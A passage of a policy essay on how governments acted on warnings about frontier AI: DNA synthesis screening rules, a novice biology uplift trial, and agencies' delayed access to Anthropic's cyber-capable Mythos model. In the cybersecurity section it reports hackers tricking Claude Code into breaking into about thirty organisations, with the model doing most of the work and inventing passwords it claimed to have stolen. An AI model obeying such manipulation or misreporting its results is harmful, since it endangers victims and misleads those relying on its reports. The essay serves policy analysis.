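Legis1 reports that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions, could not establish whether OSTP had replaced the framework. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) published a letter asking OSTP whether it planned tighter rules and what powers it needed from Congress. In September the health department's web page on the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*) still carried a notice promising an update once the new version was available.

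The old framework, which the President had ordered OSTP to replace, still had a second stage due on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble something on a government list. That matters for AI because software can now design sequences unlike anything in nature. Eleven days before the date, officials had still not issued the guidance they had promised on how to do this, as *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) points out.

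| Step in American screening policy | Date |
|---|---|
| Health department proposes voluntary guidance | November 2009 |
| Voluntary guidance issued | 2010 |
| Revised guidance | 13 October 2023 |
| Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 |
| OSTP's framework | 29 April 2024 |
| Duty on federally funded researchers begins | 26 April 2025 |
| Trump orders a replacement within 90 days | 5 May 2025 |
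| Deadline for the replacement | 3 August 2025 |
| Replacement issued | 5 November 2026 |
| Replacement in full force | October 2027 |

### The rules of November 2026

The replacement is stronger than the old framework, under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, which screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and screeners must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

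王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, collects the reactions of American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the move from voluntary screening to screening that someone checks, but he doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but finds some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover machines laboratories already own. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

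The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover private customers. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory for everyone, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The burden falls on DNA companies, so the AI companies had little to lose by signing. American DNA companies signed as well, which is more telling, even if some would be glad to see cheaper competitors bound by the same rules. Bills are pending in both chambers, and The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes the signatories' description of "a rare moment of agreement".

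Even agreement in Washington would not cover suppliers abroad. China has about 34 per cent of DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, hopes that more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

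A few weeks' notice before a launch is negligible compared with timescales like these. Even a much earlier warning might not have helped. If Biden had signed his order six months sooner and his officials had worked at the same pace, the duty on researchers would have begun in October 2024 instead of April 2025. Trump would have inherited a three-month-old rule, with suppliers already certifying themselves, and his staff might have amended it while leaving it in force. They might equally have suspended it, since he revoked the Biden order on taking office. This is guesswork, but the larger delay came after May 2025, when nobody in the White House lacked information.

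Screening software is one biological defence that has moved faster. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported using AI to design digital versions of toxins that existing screening software missed, and then patching the gaps. They could do this because the software already existed and its owners knew whom to contact. Notice of a new model's abilities could help the researchers and software owners within weeks, provided that suppliers install the patch.

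### A trial with an unclear answer

While OSTP was missing its deadline, researchers at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were testing the fear behind the warnings. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers and included Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had just strengthened its safeguards. Participants had safety training but no lessons in technique. Three of their five tasks made up a core sequence that stood in for the work of producing a virus.

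Four of the 77 chatbot users finished the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent). The difference is too small to be meaningful. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, which ran the trial, explains that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes among the chatbot users would have put them ahead.

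The chatbot users did somewhat better on the intermediate steps. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3), and they got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a chatbot lowering the chance of success to more than doubling it.

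Experts and practised forecasters had predicted much higher completion rates for the core sequence, at 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the chatbot group. METR's essay reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

There are reasons not to lower them too far. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, and 40 per cent of the chatbot users never uploaded a picture of their work, so more practised users might have got more help from the models. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* reports that SecureBio and RAND analysed the transcripts and found that the chatbots frequently gave wrong advice. Later models may make fewer mistakes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a large effect on computer-based biology tasks, where novices with AI were 4.16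 times as accurate as those without. A developer's tests before launch are much more like these computer tasks than like laboratory work.

An official deciding whether to spend money in response to a warning needs a single estimate of how much AI raises the risk, but this evidence gives several. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack by a novice that would do $100 billion of damage, and that a screening scheme costing $50 million a year would prevent a third of such attacks. Without AI, the scheme would prevent about $33 million of expected damage a year, less than it costs. If AI multiplies the risk by *r*, the scheme is worth $33 million × *r* a year, so the official should pay for it once *r* passes 1.5.

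Before the trial, the experts' forecasts implied an *r* of 27/12, or 2.25, which makes the scheme worth $75 million. The trial's middle estimate of 1.42 makes it worth $47 million, just under its cost. The ends of the interval give $25 million and $87 million, so opponents and supporters of the scheme could cite the same study. Success in a teaching exercise is also only a rough stand-in for the danger of an attack, which gives each side a further argument. The warnings of 2025 were similarly inconclusive, since both companies acted because they could not rule the danger out. That uncertainty is a good reason for a company to add safeguards, which it can loosen later, as Anthropic did in August 2026 after researchers complained, but it is less useful to a budget office.

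Better evidence would be hard to gather in time for a notice before launch. The METR essay notes that companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planning a release. This trial lasted eight weeks and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any launch, to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. This one cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost less than half as much as the coordinating office that the disclosure researchers proposed in 2024.

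## Cybersecurity: Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

A few weeks' notice could plausibly matter more in cybersecurity than in biosecurity, because a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of learning about it. In spring 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computers, created something close to an experiment. Before the announcement, Anthropic let some government bodies use the model and only described it to others, while the rest learned of it from the news. The groups were not chosen at random, because Anthropic started mainly with organisations that test models or maintain important software. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how long each body waited, and why, than of what harm the wait caused.

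### What officials could read beforehand

UK AISI had been measuring AI's hacking ability since 2023. Its testers give models tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and estimate how long a human expert would need for each. They then work out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 they estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and anyone could read in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was improving at that pace. By February 2026 they had shortened the cyber estimate to 4.7 months, but that was an internal figure. They published it only after Mythos had appeared, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

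An official planning a year ahead with the November figure would have expected models to handle hacking tasks 2.8 times as long (2^(12/8)). With the February figure, the official would have expected 5.9 times as long (2^(12/4.7)). Mythos Preview substantially exceeded both trends, so even the testers with the newest numbers would have underestimated it.

Real attacks had also provided a warning. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, described hackers who the company believed were sponsored by the Chinese state. They had tricked its coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about thirty companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Claude also invented some of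 the passwords it claimed to have stolen. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and was in contact with the authorities during the ten-day investigation that followed, so some officials knew about it well before the public did.

In the safety document for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that it expected its own models to reach its "High" level of cyber capability in the near future. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, with extra safeguards. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman announced the rating on X.

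By February, then, anyone responsible for a government network could have known that AI was getting better at hacking every few months and that spies were already using it. Mythos was still a surprise, but mainly because of how capable it was and how early it arrived.

Officials in Washington heard about the model itself before the announcement. Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had by then obtained a draft blog post in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The Axios story implies that officials had at least nine days' notice. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier, which would mean about four weeks' notice. Anthropic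 might have been able to warn them even sooner, since its co-founder Jack Clark told a conference that Mythos had surpassed every benchmark even early in its development, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

### The announcement and the British test

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorgan Chase, would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million of free use. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

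The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who repaired them before the announcement.

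UK AISI tested the model separately. Its most demanding test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. On expert-level exercises that each test a single skill, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

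A success rate of three in ten is more worrying than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert somebody. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network, but said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences.

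The model also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. Within weeks Anthropic gave the institute a newer version, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons, but an agency that Anthropic had briefed on the first results in early April would have had outdated information by May, while testers with continuing access could update theirs.

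### Who could use the model, and when

Most of the dates below come from news reports that rely on unnamed officials, so several are upper limits. The last delay is measured up to the EU's first use of any Mythos model, which was Mythos 5.

| Recipient | Learned of Mythos | Could use it | Days after 7 April | Likely causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partners | Before 7 April | Many of them weeks earlier | None | None |
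| UK AISI | Before its tests | Before deployment | None | None |
| NSA (US signals intelligence) | Not public | By about 20 April | 13 or fewer | None apparent |
| CAISI (US Commerce Department) | Before 7 April | By late April | 23 or fewer | None apparent |
| CISA (US cyber defence) | Before 7 April | About 9 June | About 63 | Staff cuts, Pentagon dispute, White House control |
| Technology chiefs of other US agencies | Briefings in early May | Some still waiting in June | 55 or more | White House control |
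| Large US banks | 7 April at the latest | JPMorgan Chase at launch; most others not public | Unknown | Unknown |
| Most new power, water and health partners | From the news | From 2 June | 56 or more | White House objections, security checks |
| ENISA (EU cyber agency) | From the news | By 10 September | 156 or fewer | Security terms, US restrictions |

Legislators also had to wait. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement, that the two companies had briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. It was one of the first such briefings for lawmakers.

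The banks heard more quickly. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to discuss the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many were already in Washington for an industry meeting. OODA Loop lists the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those who came. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, the only bank among Glasswing's named partners, could not attend.

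Accounts of the meeting's purpose differ slightly. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said it was to make sure the bankers knew the risks. Cyber Daily, citing Bloomberg, reports that Bessent and Powell also encouraged the banks to use Mythos to look for flaws. A week later, Bessent's Treasury Department was still trying to get the model.

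### CISA and the NSA

CISA protects the American government's civilian networks and advises banks, power companies and other essential industries. Anthropic briefed it before the announcement, but Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported in April that the agency did not have the model. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and belongs to the Defense Department, was already using it.

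The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would suggest the reverse. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then tried to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that would bar it from military work, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the President's directive in March. If the dispute had been the main obstacle, it should have stopped the NSA first. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* notes that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while its lawyers argued in court that those tools threatened national security.

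The dispute still slowed the civilian side. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that several people declined to discuss Mythos because of the litigation. When agencies asked whether they could use the model, the White House budget office said only that it was looking into it, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One official in that story accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in government.

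CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, the President had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, and its nominee for director had been waiting over a year for Senate confirmation. Axios could not establish whether this turmoil had slowed CISA down. The agency may have had nobody free to ask for access, or Anthropic may have preferred to start with organisations that could use the model right away. Neither CISA nor Anthropic would comment.

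The third obstacle was the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office in charge of the response. In June, Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* cited five people who said the office had not properly explained how agencies could get or use the model. One described a "general prohibition" on dealing further with Anthropic, and another said nobody had briefed their agency. Anthropic had run its own sessions for agencies' technology chiefs in early May. Another person partly defended the office, saying it had lobbied for wider access in some cases. That person also thought Mythos would not be a complete solution, because agencies would still have to check each flaw and decide what to do about it.

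CISA got the model around 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement and the same week Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a safeguarded version of Mythos's successor. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* also reports that the White House office had still not set clear rules for how CISA should use it.

The earlier formula for readiness, max(*a* − L, −A) + *b*, explains why the briefing did so little to shorten this. Here *a* is the work that needs only a briefing, L the lead time, *b* the work that needs the model, and A the time between access and launch. CISA got access after the launch, so A is minus nine weeks. Unless the preparatory work took longer than nine weeks plus the lead time, CISA could not be ready sooner than 9 + *b* weeks after the announcement, and briefing it a month earlier would have changed nothing. If *b* were eight weeks, CISA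 would be ready after 17 weeks, while a partner that got the model three weeks before the announcement, and had finished its preparations by then, would be ready after five. (The eight and three are invented figures.)

The industries that CISA advises also waited for access. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an unnamed official, that the White House objected to Anthropic raising the number of organisations with access from about 50 to 120. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* attributes the objection to the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. The expansion came on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and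 health-care bodies, which were few in the first group. Each had to meet security requirements before starting.

### ENISA's five months

The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for access to the model from outside the United States. Starting shortly after the announcement, Anthropic and the European Commission held four or five meetings, and the European Central Bank and the euro area's finance ministers pressed for access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. In the meantime, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA staff, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its own new model at the time.

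Anthropic made its offer around 1 June, after Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco for a meeting. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May and explains that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards. A source told Agence Europe that the talks were about guaranteeing "secure access" on the European side. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times, they also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when Europeans used the model. This is a reasonable worry for a public body, because an agency that uses an American company's model to search its own networks for flaws has to show the model where those flaws might be.

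The US export order of 12 June then cut off all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The order can explain only part of the delay, because it lasted 18 days and did not cover Mythos Preview, the only Mythos model publicly known when Anthropic made its offer. But after Washington lifted the order, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5. ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

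That confirmation came 156 days after the announcement. Anthropic took 55 of those days to make an offer, and terms and American restrictions took up the other 101. ENISA may have started testing somewhat before the confirmation. The public reports are not detailed enough to divide the time further.

ENISA's dealings with OpenAI went faster. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber by September, and that the Commission said on 10 September that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun rolling out a week earlier. This may be because the two companies' conditions differed. It also seems likely that agreeing on terms and a secure place to work is slow the first time, and that the next model can then follow within days. Britain had done that work long before April 2026, because UK AISI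 had tested frontier models since 2023.

The European Commission now plans a blueprint for structured access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, which Techzine says should be ready by the end of 2026. The EU's legal power to demand access is less clear. A Commission spokesman said in the spring that once the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, it would make sure to get Mythos if needed, but The Next Web wrote that the AI Act has no mechanism to compel an American company to share a model. ENISA got access a month after those powers took effect, but the Commission credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic.

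### How soon others could do the same

The delays matter less if Mythos was not so special. In Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), Clark called it "not a special model" and expected equally capable ones from other companies soon. At the same event, he estimated that rivals would take a few months to match it and Chinese open-weight models a year to a year and a half.

The forecast about rivals was right, and by one measure too cautious. By May, UK AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview but not the newer one. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI and the administration considered on par with Mythos, reached its first approved customers 80 days after the Mythos announcement and the public after 93 days.

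Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) independently estimates the lead by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch thinks some people underrated Mythos because they compared GPT-5.5 with the earlier version, and because several benchmarks had become too easy to separate the best models.

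The forecast about Chinese open-weight models can't be settled yet. AISI found that one open-weight model performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cyber tasks, and like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. If the same lag applied to Mythos, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. If developers of open-weight models also needed the seven months by which Mythos had beaten the trend, it would appear between March and June 2027, near the early end of Clark's range. Both ranges are rough extrapolations, but defenders who plan for the earlier one risk only being ready too soon.

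Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as one of Mythos's discoveries. Epoch reports AISLE's broader claim that small open models can recognise several of the showcased flaws. AISLE sells AI-based security services, so it stands to gain from the claim, but other evidence points the same way. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

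Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole operating system for it, though, because the search can produce false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 10,000 sections, one of which contains a serious flaw, and that two models both catch it. If the first also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless sections, engineers have about 200 false alarms to check. If the second wrongly flags 0.1 per cent, they have about ten. Epoch concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, partly because it can write a working attack to show that a flaw is real. Epoch has little doubt that Mythos was a large advance in writing attacks.

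An agency without Mythos could therefore have started much of the work in April with models already on sale, but this would have taken more of its engineers' time. That would have been hard for CISA, which had just lost a third of its staff.

### What briefings achieved without access

The bank meeting is the best evidence that officials used their advance notice. An unnamed source in an account carried by OODA Loop said the summons reached the bank chiefs around a dinner early that week, so it probably went out before the announcement or within hours of it. Officials would have struggled to act that quickly if they had first heard of Mythos from the press. British banking regulators also called in their banks, according to Semafor, but probably after the announcement.

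Other bodies did similar things without a briefing. Agency technology chiefs who were waiting for Mythos worked with industry to install patches faster and receive reports of flaws sooner. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, told defenders to improve detection, tighten access controls and test their own systems. After weeks with the model, UK AISI also recommended installing updates, controlling access and keeping good logs. A cyber agency can give the public much of its advice without private notice or access to the model.

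The briefing seems to have achieved little for CISA beyond what the announcement would have achieved on the same day, though the agency may have acted privately. In June, its acting director said CISA was planning, partly because of AI, a binding directive to make federal agencies deal with the most urgent flaws first. CISA could have drafted that directive from the public evidence of the previous autumn.

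Yet the work most needed was close to CISA's usual job and did not require Mythos. In mid-April, 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. By June, Anthropic was saying that the bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that the agency could play a critical coordinating role. More staff in April would probably have helped CISA more than an earlier letter from Anthropic, and perhaps more than access to the model, although this is an inference.

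### What the restricted release bought

By holding the model back, Anthropic lengthened D, the time between launch and trouble, for everyone who uses the partners' software. When Apple or Microsoft repairs an operating system, even a ministry that nobody briefed benefits as soon as it installs the update. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations publicly disclosed 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. Some of that increase may reflect the money Anthropic spent on free use rather than the model's capability.

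To see what notice alone would have bought, suppose that Anthropic had given officials the same four weeks' notice and then released Mythos to everyone on 7 April, without effective safeguards. Attackers would have had it that day, so an agency would have needed a response time of four weeks or less. Partners who had used the model for several weeks had still repaired very few of the flaws a week after the announcement. An agency with only a briefing would almost certainly have done worse. (Nobody tried this, and a company might release such a model with better safeguards.)

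The head start was shorter than the restriction because rivals were close behind. It lasted about one or two months if GPT-5.5 is the right comparison, or about three months if GPT-5.6 is. It was also not quite exclusive, because a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web. The group is not known to have attacked anyone with it.

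Some security experts thought Anthropic should have let every defender use the model, including the volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI took a middle course, releasing the less capable GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of vetted defenders on 23 April. A wider release reaches more of the people who need to fix software, but each added user increases the risk that the model will leak. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab was more troubled that a few companies "who aren't accountable to the public" were making that choice.

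The benefits also depended on how easily an owner could install fixes. Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that updating the equipment that runs a cargo ship or a phone mast is harder than running a software update. Many operators of such equipment got access in June at the earliest, by which time the head start was more than half over.

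## Which warnings governments acted on

CISA and ENISA waited weeks or months for Mythos because of staffing, contract terms and White House control, so their delays are poor evidence of whether leaders act on warnings they receive. The case for earlier notice depends on leaders acting. Since 2021, several warnings about AI have reached the White House, a cabinet secretary or Congress. For most, the public record shows who heard the warning, how long before a launch they heard it, what they did and whether their actions lasted.

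Only some of these warnings were advance notice. OpenAI showed officials GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra before releasing them, and Anthropic told officials about Mythos before announcing it. The other warnings were general or concerned products already on the market. These are still worth comparing, because officials who don't act on a public report probably wouldn't act on a private letter with the same facts.

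### A commission's report and a preview for one secretary

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In March 2021, which was 21 months before ChatGPT launched, the commissioners told Congress and the President that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI.

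Of the commission's many recommendations, Congress acted most visibly on the one to make more chips in the United States. In August 2022 it passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. The commission's advice was not the only reason for the law, since many lawmakers in both parties already worried about China and about relying on factories in Taiwan. But the commission focused mainly on military and economic rivalry, so a government that followed its advice closely would still have had nothing ready for schools in December 2022.

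In February 2023 OpenAI previewed GPT-4 for Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, about a month before it released the model on 14 March. Her department is not known to have taken any public step before the launch as a result. In April one of the department's agencies asked for public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, but by then anyone could pay to use GPT-4, and the White House was already working on AI. The preview may have made Raimondo a better-informed participant in that work, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

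It isn't obvious what Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, should have done with a month's notice of GPT-4. Her department had the power to control exports, which her successor, Howard Lutnick, used against Fable 5 in June 2026. His officials had about as much notice of Fable as she had of GPT-4. The difference was that by 2026 officials feared what a model could do to computer networks, whereas in 2023 nobody in government is known to have thought GPT-4 dangerous enough to hold back.

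### The promises and the order of 2023

The White House acted twice in 2023, and both times the main warning was public. In July, about eight months after ChatGPT's release, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments that carried no penalties. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), they agreed to promote the "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models by sharing details with a new testing body in the Commerce Department and following the government's guidelines. That body did not exist in July, so the companies must have started sharing details with it later.

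On 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT's launch, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. He based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, classes the order as applying mainly to the government and now marks it as defunct.

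President Biden's executive order on AI lasted 448 days. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, "effectively ended safety testing requirements". (The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic.) Nothing public suggests that officials had learned something reassuring about the models in between; their priorities had changed. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and in June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute.

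The institute survived, though, and some sharing continued. In the spring of 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give it early access to their models, although no law required them to. The institute, with its staff and working relationships, turned out to be harder to abolish than the reporting duty, which a president could remove with a signature.

### The order of June 2026

Mythos led the Trump administration to adopt an idea that its own officials had mocked a year earlier. Trump made that idea central to the executive order on advanced AI that he signed on 2 June 2026, 56 days after Anthropic announced the model. The gap between ChatGPT's release and Biden's order was about six times as long.

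The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* required several departments to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer could ask the government whether an unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA would decide using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before it went to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit.

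It also dealt with response time, which most discussions of notice leave out. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian government networks. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days, while technology companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Geo News, citing Politico and other outlets, also reports that David Sacks phoned the President to warn that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. White House staff, who had believed Sacks supported the order, temporarily withdrew it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a commentary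 by lawyers, interprets the 30 days as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials worried about regulation.

The time lost in the bargain can be roughly estimated. The 30-day window ends when trusted partners get the model, so the government's lead over the public is longer. For GPT-5.6 the partners' preview lasted 13 days. If that were typical, an agency given the full window would have the model 43 days before the public. The agency in the Mythos example needed eight weeks of work with the model itself. If it had finished all its other preparation, it would be ready about two weeks after the public launch. Under the industry's 14 days it would be ready about four weeks after, and under the draft's 90 days nearly seven weeks before. This assumes that the agency that needs the model is the one that gets it, which CISA's experience with Mythos gives reason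 to doubt. It also assumes that the developer uses the whole window, though "up to 30 days" would allow as few as three.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its newest models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a report by The Information that officials had raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5. According to the same report, Lutnick called Sam Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 without the approval of more agencies, after OpenAI had agreed to limit the release and shared its plans with senior officials. Officials had acted on OpenAI's notice, but the company could not tell which of them had final authority.

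The new framework was supposed to settle such questions. A White House official told Semafor that the administration finished it by the 1 August deadline. It briefed companies three days later. Accounts differ on whether anyone in industry saw the framework before then. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* lists OpenAI among the firms that had not yet seen the details. Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* cites a CNBC report that Altman had already seen the proposal. He may have seen a draft.

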